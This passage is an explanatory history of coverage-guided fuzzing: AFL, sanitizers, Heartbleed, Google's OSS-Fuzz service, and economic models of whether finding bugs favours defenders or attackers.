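The feedback comes from extra instructions that AFL adds when the compiler builds the program under test. They sit at the program's branches, the points where it can continue in more than one way, and record each step from one point to the next in a small table. AFL then repeats a loop, which *The afl-fuzz approach* and AFL++'s *Technical Details* describe (AFL++ is the project that carries on Zalewski's work):

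1. Take a file from the queue, which at first holds only the files the user supplied.
2. Shorten the file as far as possible without changing what the program does with it.
3. Make many altered copies. AFL starts with orderly changes, such as flipping each bit in turn or adding small numbers, and later combines random changes and splices files together.
4. Run the program on each copy and compare the recorded steps with those from all earlier runs.
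5. If a copy caused a step never seen before, add it to the queue. If it crashed the program, save it for someone to examine. Discard the rest.
6. Go on to the next file in the queue.

AFL also keeps a copy that makes the program repeat a step much more often than before. Running a piece of code twice instead of once counts as new behaviour, but running a loop 48 times instead of 47 does not.

Suppose an image program accepts only files that begin with the four characters PIC1. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that fills the first four bytes at random needs about 4.3 billion (256⁴) runs on average to match them. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days.

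If AFL starts with a file that contains AAAA, the program compares the first letter with P and rejects the file. Eventually AFL tries PAAA, and the program reaches the second comparison before rejecting it. AFL keeps PAAA because that comparison is a new step, and goes on to find PIAA, PICA and finally PIC1.

If each copy changes one of the four bytes to a random value, the chance of getting the next letter right is 1/4 × 1/256, or one in 1,024. Four letters take about 4,096 runs if AFL always works on its newest file. If it divides its time equally among all the files it has kept, the four stages take one, two, three and four times 1,024 runs, for a total of 10,240, or about ten seconds. In a file of 1,000 bytes, the chance per copy falls to one in 256,000, and even always working on the newest file takes about a million runs, so shortening files first is worthwhile.

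This works only if the code checks the letters one at a time, with a branch for each. If it compares all four as a single number, PIC0 takes the same path as AAAA. AFL then has no partial success to keep and is back to 4.3 billion guesses. The program in the SAGE example checks its four-byte number this way.

One remedy is to supply a starting file that already passes the check. Another is to give the fuzzer a dictionary of words that the format uses. A third is to have the compiler break the comparison into pieces. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (August 2016) introduced laf-intel, an add-on that did this so that AFL could find the number by itself.

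*Technical Details* also compares AFL with blind fuzzing on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a file. Both started from a dummy text file that reached 156 blocks of the program's code. With a comparable number of runs, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks and AFL reached 1,765. AFL had by then built a list of four edits in the right format, while blind fuzzing had produced only the first four characters. The gap was much smaller in a second test, which began with a valid list of edits and used simpler mutations. Blind fuzzing reached 1,101 blocks and AFL reached 1,452. This is only one program, but it suggests that feedback helps most when good starting files are lacking. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes an extreme case, in which Zalewski ran AFL on a program that reads JPEG pictures, starting from a file containing only the word "hello". To his surprise, AFL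 produced valid JPEGs.

AFL was also easier to use than its predecessors. In *Fuzzing Code with AFL*, Gutmann (2016) complained that earlier fuzzers had hardly any documentation and needed a lot of manual work.

### Sanitizers make silent errors visible

A fuzzer that detects only crashes misses any mistake that doesn't cause one. For example, if a program sets aside ten bytes of memory for some data but tries to read twenty, it will usually read the next ten bytes in memory too and keep running.

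AddressSanitizer, which Chrome's team had used in ClusterFuzz, catches this by placing forbidden zones around each block of memory. The compiler adds a check before each memory access, and if the program touches a forbidden zone, it stops and prints its location in the code. The sanitizer also keeps freed memory off limits for a while, because code that continues to use freed memory is another common source of vulnerabilities. A developer who has the input file can normally reproduce the failure.

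These checks have to be fast, because a fuzzer runs the program millions of times. In *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015), the security journalist Hanno Böck says AddressSanitizer slows a program by a factor of about 1.8, and Valgrind, an older tool for finding memory errors, by a factor of about 20. A million runs that take 17 minutes without checks would take half an hour with AddressSanitizer and over five hours with Valgrind.

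Other sanitizers detect different mistakes, such as using memory before anything has been stored in it. A sanitizer effectively defines what counts as a failure, so adding a new one can make old tests useful again. In 2022, a sanitizer that detects unexpected system commands found a flaw in TinyGLTF, a library that loads 3D models. A malicious model could have made a program using the library run an attacker's commands without causing a memory error.

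### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, which became public on 7 April 2014, was a silent memory error in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt its traffic. Computers on an encrypted connection can send each other short "heartbeat" messages to check that the other is still there. The sender states how long the message is, and the receiver sends the contents back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker who overstated it also received whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include private keys.

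The flaw had been in released versions for two years. According to Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022), it could have affected almost every internet user, even though it was a fairly simple bug that fuzzing could have detected. Few projects fuzzed their code at the time because fuzzing took developers a lot of manual work.

Neel Mehta of Google and the company Codenomicon found it independently. Codenomicon, which grew out of the Oulu group behind PROTOS, used a fuzzer built specially for the encryption protocol. People could only speculate about whether a general-purpose fuzzer could also have found it until Böck tried one a year later.

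Böck took the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL and tried not to use what he knew about the bug. AFL could feed a program only files, but OpenSSL reads messages from a network, so he wrote a harness, a small program that passes generated inputs to the code under test. The harness connected two copies of OpenSSL without a network, saved the messages they exchanged as files, and could replace any message with a file from AFL. He fuzzed only the first message of the connection. After about six hours on one machine, AddressSanitizer stopped the program as the heartbeat code read some 32,000 bytes that it shouldn't have. Kostya Serebryany of Google soon found the same bug in less time with libFuzzer, another free fuzzer.

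AFL probably wouldn't have prevented Heartbleed, however. Böck pointed out that in early 2014 AFL was barely known and much harder to use, and that he had once failed to get an earlier version to work with AddressSanitizer. His test suggests only that by 2015 one person with free tools and a suitable harness could find a bug of this kind in an afternoon. Wheeler (2015), who had suggested this combination in an earlier essay on Heartbleed, urged developers who write in C and similar languages to start using it.

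On the day Böck published the result, Zalewski (2015), who wrote AFL, asked on a mailing list why nobody had done this with AFL before, and whether it had been too hard to set up. Arnold (2015), of the Linux company Canonical, replied that saving messages as files was clever but would take some effort and wouldn't extend far beyond the opening messages of a few protocols. The obstacle here was labor rather than computing time, since six hours had been enough. Someone had to write a harness for each library, and many of those libraries depended on volunteers.

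### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service for continuous fuzzing, on 1 December 2016, and later gave Heartbleed as the reason. Continuous fuzzing runs fuzzers constantly on each new version of a program. Google developed the service with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a body backed by the Linux Foundation. The initiative's members included Amazon Web Services, Cisco and IBM, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches new security service for open-source software* (2016).

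Google supplies the computing power and runs the fuzzing on ClusterFuzz, the same system that tests Chrome. To qualify, a project must be open source and either have many users or be critical to the world's IT infrastructure. Makers of closed-source software can instead run ClusterFuzz, which is itself open source, on their own machines.

The project's maintainers or outside volunteers write the harness. In OSS-Fuzz, this is usually a short function that passes a string of bytes to the library, so the fuzzer can call it repeatedly without restarting a program. Google prefers maintainers to keep the harness with the project's code, so that their ordinary tests will show if a change breaks it. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* warns that harnesses written by outsiders may quickly stop working. It adds that outsiders may not receive reports of the security bugs their harnesses find,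 which stops people from volunteering in order to collect zero-days.

Google also pays people for this work. From 2017, a project could earn $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for an ideal set-up. Part of the $20,000 required a harness that covered more than 80% of the code. Ruhstaller and Chang (2018) explain in *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz* that the money was meant to offset the cost and effort of setting up fuzzing properly. By early 2023, the programme had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors, an average of roughly $9,000 each, according to Google's *Taking the next step* (2023). Google then raised the maximum to $30,000, and later that year it began using language models to write some harnesses.

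### From a crash to a closed report

OSS-Fuzz builds each project once a day by default and fuzzes the result. When ClusterFuzz finds a crash, it first checks whether it has already found the same bug. This is difficult because, as *Technical Details* explains, two unrelated bugs can cause crashes in the same widely used function, and one bug can crash a program by many routes. AFL counts a crash as new if the run included a step absent from all earlier crashes or lacked a step common to all of them.

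For a new bug, ClusterFuzz shortens the input that triggers it, as it does for Chrome, and then searches for the change that introduced the bug. It starts with an old version that works and a recent one that crashes, builds and tests the version halfway between them, and keeps halving the interval (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026, *Raise or Check?*). Ten builds are enough to narrow about 1,000 changes to one.

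The report goes to the project's developers through a tracker that outsiders cannot read. After they change the code, ClusterFuzz runs the saved input again and closes the report if the failure no longer occurs. A developer who misunderstands the bug therefore finds out quickly.

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) reproduces a 2020 bug report for binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. The bug entered the code between 17 and 19 December 2019. ClusterFuzz reported it about three weeks later, on 10 January, and confirmed the fix the next day. The report became public on 10 February.

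If developers do nothing, the report becomes public after 90 days. Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines* allow another 14 days when a patch already has a release date. The deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but it also means that attackers can learn about any bug left unfixed. The guidelines call for publication as soon as a fix is released, but Ding and Le Goues describe a delay of up to 30 days, which matches the binutils case.

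That delay protects users less than it seems to, because the corrected source code is already public. In *Architecture*, a page of the service's documentation, Google asks developers to write "Credit to OSS-Fuzz" in the note accompanying each fix. Anyone looking for fixes that users have not yet installed can search for those words.

### Growth from 2016 to 2026

FreeType, a library that displays text on more than a billion devices, was part of the trials before OSS-Fuzz launched. According to Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), the FreeType fuzzer found a new memory error a few hours after the change that caused it, and the maintainer fixed the error within the day.

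At launch, OSS-Fuzz ran about four trillion test cases a week. Five months later it ran ten trillion a day, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). That daily rate was 200,000 times ClusterFuzz's for Chrome in 2012, although OSS-Fuzz's tests were much smaller, since each called one function instead of opening a page in a browser. Feedback still matters at this speed, because guessing an eight-byte value blindly would take the entire service about 5,000 years.

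| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | several | 150 | no figure |
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 |
| November 2018 | no figure | over 9,000 | no figure |
| September 2022 | 700 | over 26,000 | over 8,000 |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | over 8,800 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 |

Google published all of these counts, the last on the project's page, *OSS-Fuzz*. The bug column is inconsistent because the 2017 figure includes the 264 vulnerabilities, which Google called potential, while the 2022 figure excludes vulnerabilities. The later figures probably exclude them too, but the announcements are unclear. Google has published no newer exact total, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) mentions only "tens of thousands of bugs". The number of projects has kept growing, reaching 1,320 in August 2025, according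 to Kato and colleagues.

OSS-Fuzz found about 120 vulnerabilities a month on average until February 2023 and about 155 a month over the next 27 months. The number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in the projects that joined first may still have been falling, because the totals also include old bugs in projects that joined later.

### What defenders gained from a tool anyone could download

Attackers could use AFL from the day it came out. OSS-Fuzz later helped them further, because its harnesses and coverage reports are public. The service began more than two and a half years after AFL's release, and a project that joined in 2023 did so more than eight years after that release. The people known to have fuzzed shared libraries in the meantime, such as Böck, reported what they found. As with the earlier fuzzers, it is unknown how many others kept their finds to themselves.

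Central computing gave defenders an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than a reader might expect from ten trillion tests a day. Divided equally among the 47 projects of May 2017, those tests come to about 2.5 million a second for each project. If one processor core runs 10,000 tests a second, an attacker interested in a single library could match this with 250 cores, which a government could easily afford. Defenders save more because Google pays once for a search that protects every user of the library, while attackers who don't share their finds must each pay for their own search.

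Automatic confirmation spared volunteers much of the sorting that Charlie Miller and Ben Nagy had to do. Attackers can automate part of this work too, but they still have to pick out the exploitable crashes. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* adds that OSS-Fuzz reports slow runs and wasted memory, which people hunting for vulnerabilities rarely report. Fixing these problems makes later fuzzing faster and so more likely to find security bugs.

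Early access to new code works differently in open source than in Chrome or Windows. Attackers can read a change to OpenSSL or FreeType as soon as the developers can. But a bug in that change is of little use to them until the change reaches users in a release, and OSS-Fuzz can often find the bug within hours. In the model above, suppose testing before release stops half of the 20 new vulnerabilities that would otherwise arrive each month. The number that attackers hold in the steady state then falls from 20 to 10. The number of fixes missing from an average machine also halves, which no amount of faster searching after release could achieve.

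Defenders can also fix the bugs they find, and once users update, every attacker who knew of a fixed bug loses it. Even if an attacker finds a bug first, defenders can still find it later. How often attackers lose bugs this way depends on how often defenders find the ones attackers already know. In 2015, Böck found two bugs in OpenSSL by fuzzing, then learned that Brian Carpenter, who was fuzzing it at the same time, had already found both. OSS-Fuzz and an outside researcher also found the same bug at least once in the project's first five months. These cases show that people who fuzz the same code find some of the same bugs, but they don't show how often attackers lose bugs, because attackers seldom announce it.

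Only the maintainers can turn a bug report into a fix, and running the fuzzing on Google's machines did not give them more time to do so. In 2017, Google acknowledged that setting up the fuzzing and fixing all the bugs it found was often a lot of work for people who wrote the software in their spare time. Nine years later, Kilian and Ingram still describe new findings as a burden on maintainers. OSS-Fuzz has started attaching AI-written patches to some of its reports.

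## 2002 to 2022: models of whether finding more bugs helps the defender

Google pays for OSS-Fuzz on the assumption that attackers are worse off whenever a defender finds and fixes a bug. Researchers began debating this assumption in 2002, in a dispute over whether making a program's code open source helps attackers or defenders more.

### Equal help for both sides

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, publishing a system's code makes no difference to its security, because it makes bugs easier to find for attackers and defenders alike. The same reasoning applies to fuzzers and any other tool that makes bugs easier to find.

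Anderson took the mathematics from the study of software reliability. Suppose bug number $i$ has a small chance $E_i$ of turning up in any one test. After $t$ tests, the chance that nobody has found it is $e^{-E_i t}$. If developers fix each bug as soon as a test reveals it, the chance that the next test reveals another is

$$E(t) = \sum_i E_i e^{-E_i t} \approx \frac{k}{t}.$$

(The paper's main text omits the factor $E_i$ from the sum, but the appendix includes it.) The constant $k$ depends on how good the code was to begin with. The rate falls slowly because early tests remove the easy bugs and leave the hard ones. If $k$ is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once in 10,000 hours, and halving that rate takes another 10,000 hours of testing.

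Now suppose the company withholds its source code, so that every bug becomes $\lambda$ times harder to find. Each remaining bug is harder to hit, but more bugs remain, because earlier testing was less effective too. The two effects cancel:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{k}{t/\lambda} = \frac{k}{t}.$$

An attacker looking for a bug is also running tests, so $k/t$ is the attacker's chance of success as well.

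The result holds only if the software has many independent bugs, the search for them is random and each one is fixed immediately. Anderson didn't think real software met these conditions. In a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he compares his result to the economic theorem that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions don't, and the theorem is useful because it draws attention to the conditions they fail to meet.

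One of those conditions is time. Anderson notes that $k/t$ holds only at equilibrium, so the equality doesn't cover the period just after a new tool appears. His formula can still give a rough idea of that period, although he didn't use it this way. Suppose defenders have tested a program for five years when a tool arrives that makes every test ten times as effective. On the first day, an attacker with the tool finds bugs at ten times the old rate, because nobody has yet removed the bugs that have just become easy to find. If defenders adopt the tool on the same day, the rate after $u$ years is $10k/(5+10u)$. That is five times the old rate after six months, over three times after a year, and equal to the old rate after four and a half years. In the illustrative model above, where all bugs are equally hard to find, the worst was over within months. When difficulty varies widely, a tool that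 helps both sides equally can leave defenders worse off for years.

Anderson lists other departures from the ideal, and several matter for fuzzing. Bugs are often of the same kind. Many vulnerabilities of his time let an attacker overflow a fixed area of memory, and he suggests that this helped attackers at first, because one program that fed software unsuitable inputs could find them in many targets. Later, compiler protections, code analysis and better training may have moved the advantage to defenders. Testers also differ, so a second person may quickly find several bugs in a program that the first tested until it seemed reliable. And programmers keep adding code, so the number of bugs may level off, with each release adding about as many as testing removed since the last one.

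His most worrying case is a program with a million bugs, each so obscure that finding it takes a billion hours on average. An attacker needs only one bug, and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is one in a thousand.

### Rescorla's doubt

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) raised a more basic objection. When a researcher reports a vulnerability and the software's maker publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw while most machines still lack the patch. If the researcher had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would have found it.

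Let $C_{pub}$ be the damage from attacks after publication, and $C_{priv}$ the extra damage if an attacker finds the bug first and uses it in secret. Let $p_r$ be the chance that an attacker would eventually find a bug its discoverer kept quiet about. Publishing costs $C_{pub}$ for certain. Keeping quiet costs $C_{priv} + C_{pub}$, but only with probability $p_r$. Publication therefore reduces the expected damage only if

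$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}.$$

$p_r$ has to exceed 50% if secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, and 80% if they do a quarter as much. Rescorla thought secret attacks usually did less damage, because few people take part in them and heavy use tends to alert the victims.

He tried to estimate $p_r$ from the rate at which people found vulnerabilities. If finders were using up a limited stock of bugs, that rate should fall as a program aged, and any given bug would have a fair chance of being found. If the rate stayed level, the stock was so large that two people would rarely find the same bug.

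Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities, as of May 2003, to study particular versions of four operating systems: Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. Each had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities, and none showed a statistically significant fall in the rate of discovery, whether he fitted a straight line or an exponential curve. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered released software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

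The most favourable reading Rescorla could give the data was a slow decline across the whole set. The paper gives the half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while the fitted curve implies 2.8. Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every bug, later damage is better than damage now. With damage discounted at 3% a year, publishing at once is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a defender. At a discount rate of 12%, the threshold is 52%.

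Rescorla's tests were weak, however. With only a few dozen bugs spread over several years, he could easily have missed a slow decline. He said he could not rule out a constant rate, which is a more modest claim than his title suggests. He also limited his argument to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and thought research on automatic bug-finding might well be worthwhile.

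Replies to Rescorla came quickly. Kurt Seifried wrote that attackers would look for bugs whatever defenders decided, which is true, but $p_r$ already accounts for this. Ariel Waissbein argued that studying bugs is useful when people learn from them and build general defences, a benefit the inequality leaves out. Birger Toedtmann objected that the model omitted the damage from automated, large-scale attacks. If someone used a secret bug to attack machines in bulk, $C_{priv}$ could be far larger than Rescorla assumed.

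Thor Lancelot Simon disputed the central assumption, saying that in his experience other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla, who like Simon had not measured how often this happened, answered that obvious, serious bugs often survived for years without anyone publishing them, which suggested that people were finding different bugs.

Fuzzing before release avoids the problem. For bugs like the 44 that Chrome's developers fixed before a stable release, $C_{pub}$ is close to zero, so fixing them is worthwhile even if attackers would rarely have found them. Rescorla's argument applies to undiscovered bugs in released software, so it concerns the transient. As he recognised, faster updates weaken the argument because they reduce $C_{pub}$.

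### A slow decline in OpenBSD

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested Rescorla's finding on better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. If even this system showed no improvement, others probably wouldn't either.

Ozment and Schechter collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Rescorla had inferred each bug's age from the versions listed in the index, which often omitted old versions. Ozment and Schechter instead searched the project's stored history for the version in which each flaw first appeared. They called a flaw foundational if it was already in version 2.3, the first in the study, and found that 87 of the 140 were foundational.

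Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical test of the kind Rescorla had used showed a significant decline by the end of the sixth year. But the decline was slow, and half of the reported foundational flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. Including flaws still undiscovered in 2005 could only raise that median.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven models from reliability engineering, and only one, Musa's logarithmic model, fitted the data and predicted it acceptably. In the long run, it has the same shape as Anderson's $k/t$. According to the fitted curve, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to 42 over seven and a half years. If the curve continued, the gap would take 14 years to double again.

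At least 61% of the lines in the last version were unchanged since the first, so old code was still a large part of what an attacker could search. The developers also did not clearly get better at avoiding mistakes. The number of reported flaws per million new lines varied widely between versions, partly because new security features attracted more attention.

The main weakness, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, is that they could not measure how hard people were looking for bugs, and reports would also fall if researchers lost interest in old code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They too found that both programs became more secure with age and that newer code was not necessarily safer.

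A slow decline fits Rescorla's data about as well as no decline does. The OpenBSD study makes it hard to argue that fixing bugs has no effect on the number of bugs left, but it doesn't settle whether his inequality holds, because that depends on whether attackers would have found the same bugs.

### How often two people find the same bug

As in the photo viewer example, a fix deprives an attacker of a zero-day only if it removes a bug the attacker already knows. Counting fixes therefore doesn't measure how much attackers have lost, and several researchers have tried to measure rediscovery instead.

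In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment made an early estimate of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered. He found that just under 8% of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder.

Two studies from 2017 gave figures that seem to conflict on how often different people find the same vulnerability. RAND, an American research institute, studied zero-days from an exploit developer's private holdings. According to RAND's press release, as quoted by the security company Flashpoint, the chance of someone else finding a given zero-day was about 5.7% a year, and the average zero-day lasted 6.9 years. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software makers and found that 12.7% had a second, independent discoverer. The figure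 was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

RAND's figure is a yearly rate, while Herr and colleagues gave the share of bugs that were reported twice. If RAND's rate stayed constant, other people would find about a third of the bugs within seven years, well above 12.7%. In the data from Herr and colleagues, over 60% of the rediscoveries for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Once a maker fixes a bug, people who test the current version can no longer find it, so there is little time for a second report.

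The bugs also differed, because exploit developers keep flaws that are useful and, preferably, hard for others to find. Such hard bugs may stay secret for years. People who report bugs for a reward want to be first, and many of them look in the same places, so several people find the same easy bugs at about the same time.

The result also depended on the definition of an independent finder. In October 2017, Herr and colleagues lowered the rates they had published for Chrome and Firefox that July by about three percentage points, because they had counted duplicate reports that ClusterFuzz generated automatically and repeat reports by the same person. They still count bugs reported by both ClusterFuzz and someone else, so part of the Chrome figure measures overlap between people and a fuzzer.

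In Rescorla's inequality, a $p_r$ of 12.7% means that publication is worthwhile only if secret attacks do about seven times as much damage as public ones. If $p_r$ is one third, as RAND's rate implies over seven years, they need to do twice as much. But neither study measured $p_r$. Most of the people in Herr's data were defenders who found each other's bugs, and RAND followed the stock of a single developer. Evidence on attackers' holdings more generally is sparse. Herr and colleagues mention five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency. Someone had already found one of the five in use elsewhere, and the software's maker had patched it, but Herr and colleagues advise against reading much into that 20%.

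The rediscovery rate also depends on the tools people use, so no single rate is likely to hold for long. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment criticises most work in the field for assuming that discoveries are independent. Two people who run the same fuzzer with the same harness will find many of the same bugs. A rediscovery rate estimated from when people mostly read code by hand may be far too low for people who share a fuzzer and harness.

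### Why searching harder can help attackers first and defenders later

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to Murphy and Stone's summary, the extra investment tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker can use any bug the defender has missed, but a program that doesn't change has a limited number of bugs, so a defender who invests enough can find nearly all of them.

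Take a program with $N$ bugs, and let each side find a share $p$ of them, independently of the other. The defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker is left with the bugs that it found and the defender missed:

$$N p (1-p).$$

| Share each side finds | Usable bugs for the attacker, out of 100 | Chance of at least one, if the program has only 10 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 61% |
| 30% | 21 | 91% |
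| 50% | 25 | 94% |
| 70% | 21 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 9% |

A new tool that raises both shares from 10% to 30% gives the attacker 12 more usable bugs, while one that raises them from 70% to 90% leaves the attacker with 12 fewer. Both tools raise each side's share by 20 percentage points, so the different results come from the starting point.

When the two search rates are equal, the illustrative model above produces the same curve over time. The curve peaks at 250 bugs out of 1,000, when each side has found half the bugs. Anderson's program with a million obscure bugs is at the far left of the curve. If both sides search for a million hours, each finds 0.1% of the bugs, and the attacker can use nearly everything it finds.

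The right-hand column is less encouraging for defenders. When both sides have found 90% of a small stock of bugs, an attacker who needs only one still has a 61% chance of getting it, so a defender who wants to deny the attacker even one must find nearly all of them.

This argument assumes that the defender keeps up with the attacker. Murphy and Stone object that many companies invest very little in defence. If the share of bugs the attacker finds rises to 90% while the defender's stays at 10%, the attacker has 81 usable bugs out of 100, and the defender's position does not improve later. The argument also assumes that the program does not change, since new code moves both sides back towards the left of the table. Overlap between the bugs the two sides find helps the defender. If both find exactly the same bugs, the attacker has no usable ones at any level of investment.

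### The rising cost of each new bug

Reaching 99% is hard because each additional bug takes much more computing power to find. In *On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found that adding machines lets a fuzzer find the same bugs proportionally faster, but that the computing power needed for each additional new bug grows exponentially.

Suppose the easiest bug in a program takes one machine a day to find on average, the next takes two days, the next four, and so on. In one day, 1,024 machines can find the same bugs that one machine would find in almost three years. To find about one more bug in that day, the owner has to double the number of machines to 2,048, and to find about one more after that, double it again to 4,096.

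This follows from Anderson's formula as well. If the rate of discovery is $k/t$, the number of new bugs found as testing grows from $t_1$ to $t_2$ is

$$k \ln\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

The number of new bugs found depends on the ratio of the two amounts of machine time, so going from one machine-year to two yields as many new bugs as going from 100 to 200. In the doubling example, $k$ is about 1.44, which gives one new bug per doubling.

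If a defender has fuzzed this program on 100 machines for five years, and an attacker starts today with the same fuzzer and another 100 machines, the attacker will find about 16 bugs in the first year. The defender will already have fixed almost all of them, and on average only about a quarter of one bug will be new. All 16 would have been usable if nobody had fuzzed the program before. To have a good chance of finding a usable bug, the attacker must either fuzz the program about as much as the defender has or try many programs. Fuzzing a hundred programs with the same history for a year would yield about 26 usable bugs, at a hundred times the cost.

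Whoever has searched longest has a strong steady-state advantage, so years of routine fuzzing can protect a program even when the fuzzer is free to everyone. An attacker gains much less from using ten times as many machines than from using a method that finds different bugs.

The defender's past searching protects it only against attackers who repeat the same search. If the attacker has a tool a hundred times as efficient at finding the same bugs, the expected number of usable bugs it finds in the first year rises from 0.25 to more than four. If the tool finds bugs that the fuzzer could never reach, the defender's five years of searching give no protection against it. New code hasn't been searched at all, so the defender has to start again with every change.

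### Speed, variety and the patching race

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, used models like these to ask what AI might change. They assume that the rate of discovery after $t$ weeks is

$$R(t) = C t^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ sets the initial rate and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls. From earlier experiments they take values of $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers, and about 0.4 for the crowd of people who report bugs for rewards.

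If $\alpha$ is above 1, the total number of bugs a searcher will ever find is finite. With the values that Lohn and Jackson use for a fuzzer, it finds about 43 bugs after the first week, nearly all of them within two months. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the total grows without limit. With their values for a crowd of people, the searchers find about 97 bugs in the first year and 416 in ten years. The two sets of figures come from different software, so they don't show that people find more bugs than fuzzers, but the curves do have different shapes. Anderson's $k/t$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, where the total also grows without limit but the time needed to find each new bug grows exponentially.

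Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster tools help defenders, who can find all the vulnerabilities such tools will detect before releasing a program. Tools that find a wider variety of vulnerabilities, which Lohn and Jackson call creative, might do more harm than good, because they would keep finding vulnerabilities long after release for attackers to use and defenders to fix.

The second conclusion depends on Rescorla's question of whether attackers would have found the same bugs anyway. If they would have, a defender with a creative tool leaves them fewer bugs to exploit. If not, the defender mostly produces more patches for attackers to study. Lohn and Jackson don't include rediscovery, so their model can't be used to tell which is the case. They also acknowledge that no program has infinitely many bugs, and that a curve with $\alpha$ below 1 must eventually bend downwards. Their estimate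 of $C$ relies on fuzzing data from a run of only 18 days, which is weak evidence that a fuzzer runs out of bugs to find.

Lohn and Jackson's other model follows a single vulnerability after it becomes public. A machine is exposed if an exploit exists and it has no patch. In the data they fitted, about half of vulnerabilities have an exploit within 50 days. Once a patch exists, half of all machines have installed it after 100 days. For flaws that become public before there is a patch, the share of machines exposed peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

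They then speed up one stage at a time. If users install patches five times as fast, the peak falls by about 25%. If makers write patches instantly, it falls by only about 13%, because writing a patch was never the main delay. If attackers and makers both become instantaneous, about 30% more machines are exposed on day 100 than before. Lohn and Jackson also write that fivefold faster installation would cut exposure on day 100 by "400 percent", which is impossible. Their equations show a fall to roughly a quarter of the earlier level, so they probably meant a factor of four. The same equations give these shares:

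| What changes | Machines exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% |
| Makers write patches instantly | 31% |
| Users install patches five times as fast | 10% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Both exploits and patches are instant | 50% |
| Exploits are instant and users install five times as fast | 15% |

An equal improvement on both sides hurts defenders here because faster coding removes the attackers' delay in writing exploits but not the defenders' main delay, which is waiting for users to install patches. If exploits are instant, every unpatched machine is exposed from the first day.

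These results cover the 22% of vulnerabilities that became public before a patch existed. For the other 78%, the maker had a patch ready on the day of publication, so the second row is closer to today's situation, and the fifth row shows how instant exploits would change it. The installation times come from a 2015 study and are much longer than those for automatic updates of Chrome or Windows today, but they are still a fair warning for organisations that take months to install patches.

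Of these researchers, Anderson alone discusses transients by name, so the table below includes implications that the others did not spell out.

| Model | Transient | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Either side may gain, depending on who adapts first | Easier bug-finding helps both equally, and new code replaces the bugs that testing removes |
| Rescorla | Each public fix brings attacks on machines that lack it | The stock may barely shrink, so those attacks may buy little safety |
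| Ozment and Schechter | Old code goes on yielding vulnerabilities for years | Reports from unchanged code slowly decline |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | Attackers gain until each side has found about half of the bugs | Defenders gain beyond that point, if they keep investing and the code stays fixed |
| Böhme and Falk | A new fuzzer quickly finds many bugs for whoever runs it first | Repeating a long search yields almost nothing new |
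| Lohn and Jackson, discovery | Faster tools bring a burst of bugs, which does least harm before release | Simple fuzzers run dry, while more varied searches keep finding bugs |
| Lohn and Jackson, patching | Instant exploits expose every unpatched machine at once | Exposure depends mainly on how fast users install patches |

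## 2018 to 2025: what continuous fuzzing changed and what it left exposed

In Anderson's model, years of searching a program that never changes keep reducing the rate of bug discovery towards zero, whereas in the illustrative model the rate settles at the rate at which programmers add new bugs. Google publishes most of OSS-Fuzz's bug reports, build logs and coverage figures, so researchers have been able to check what happened in practice.

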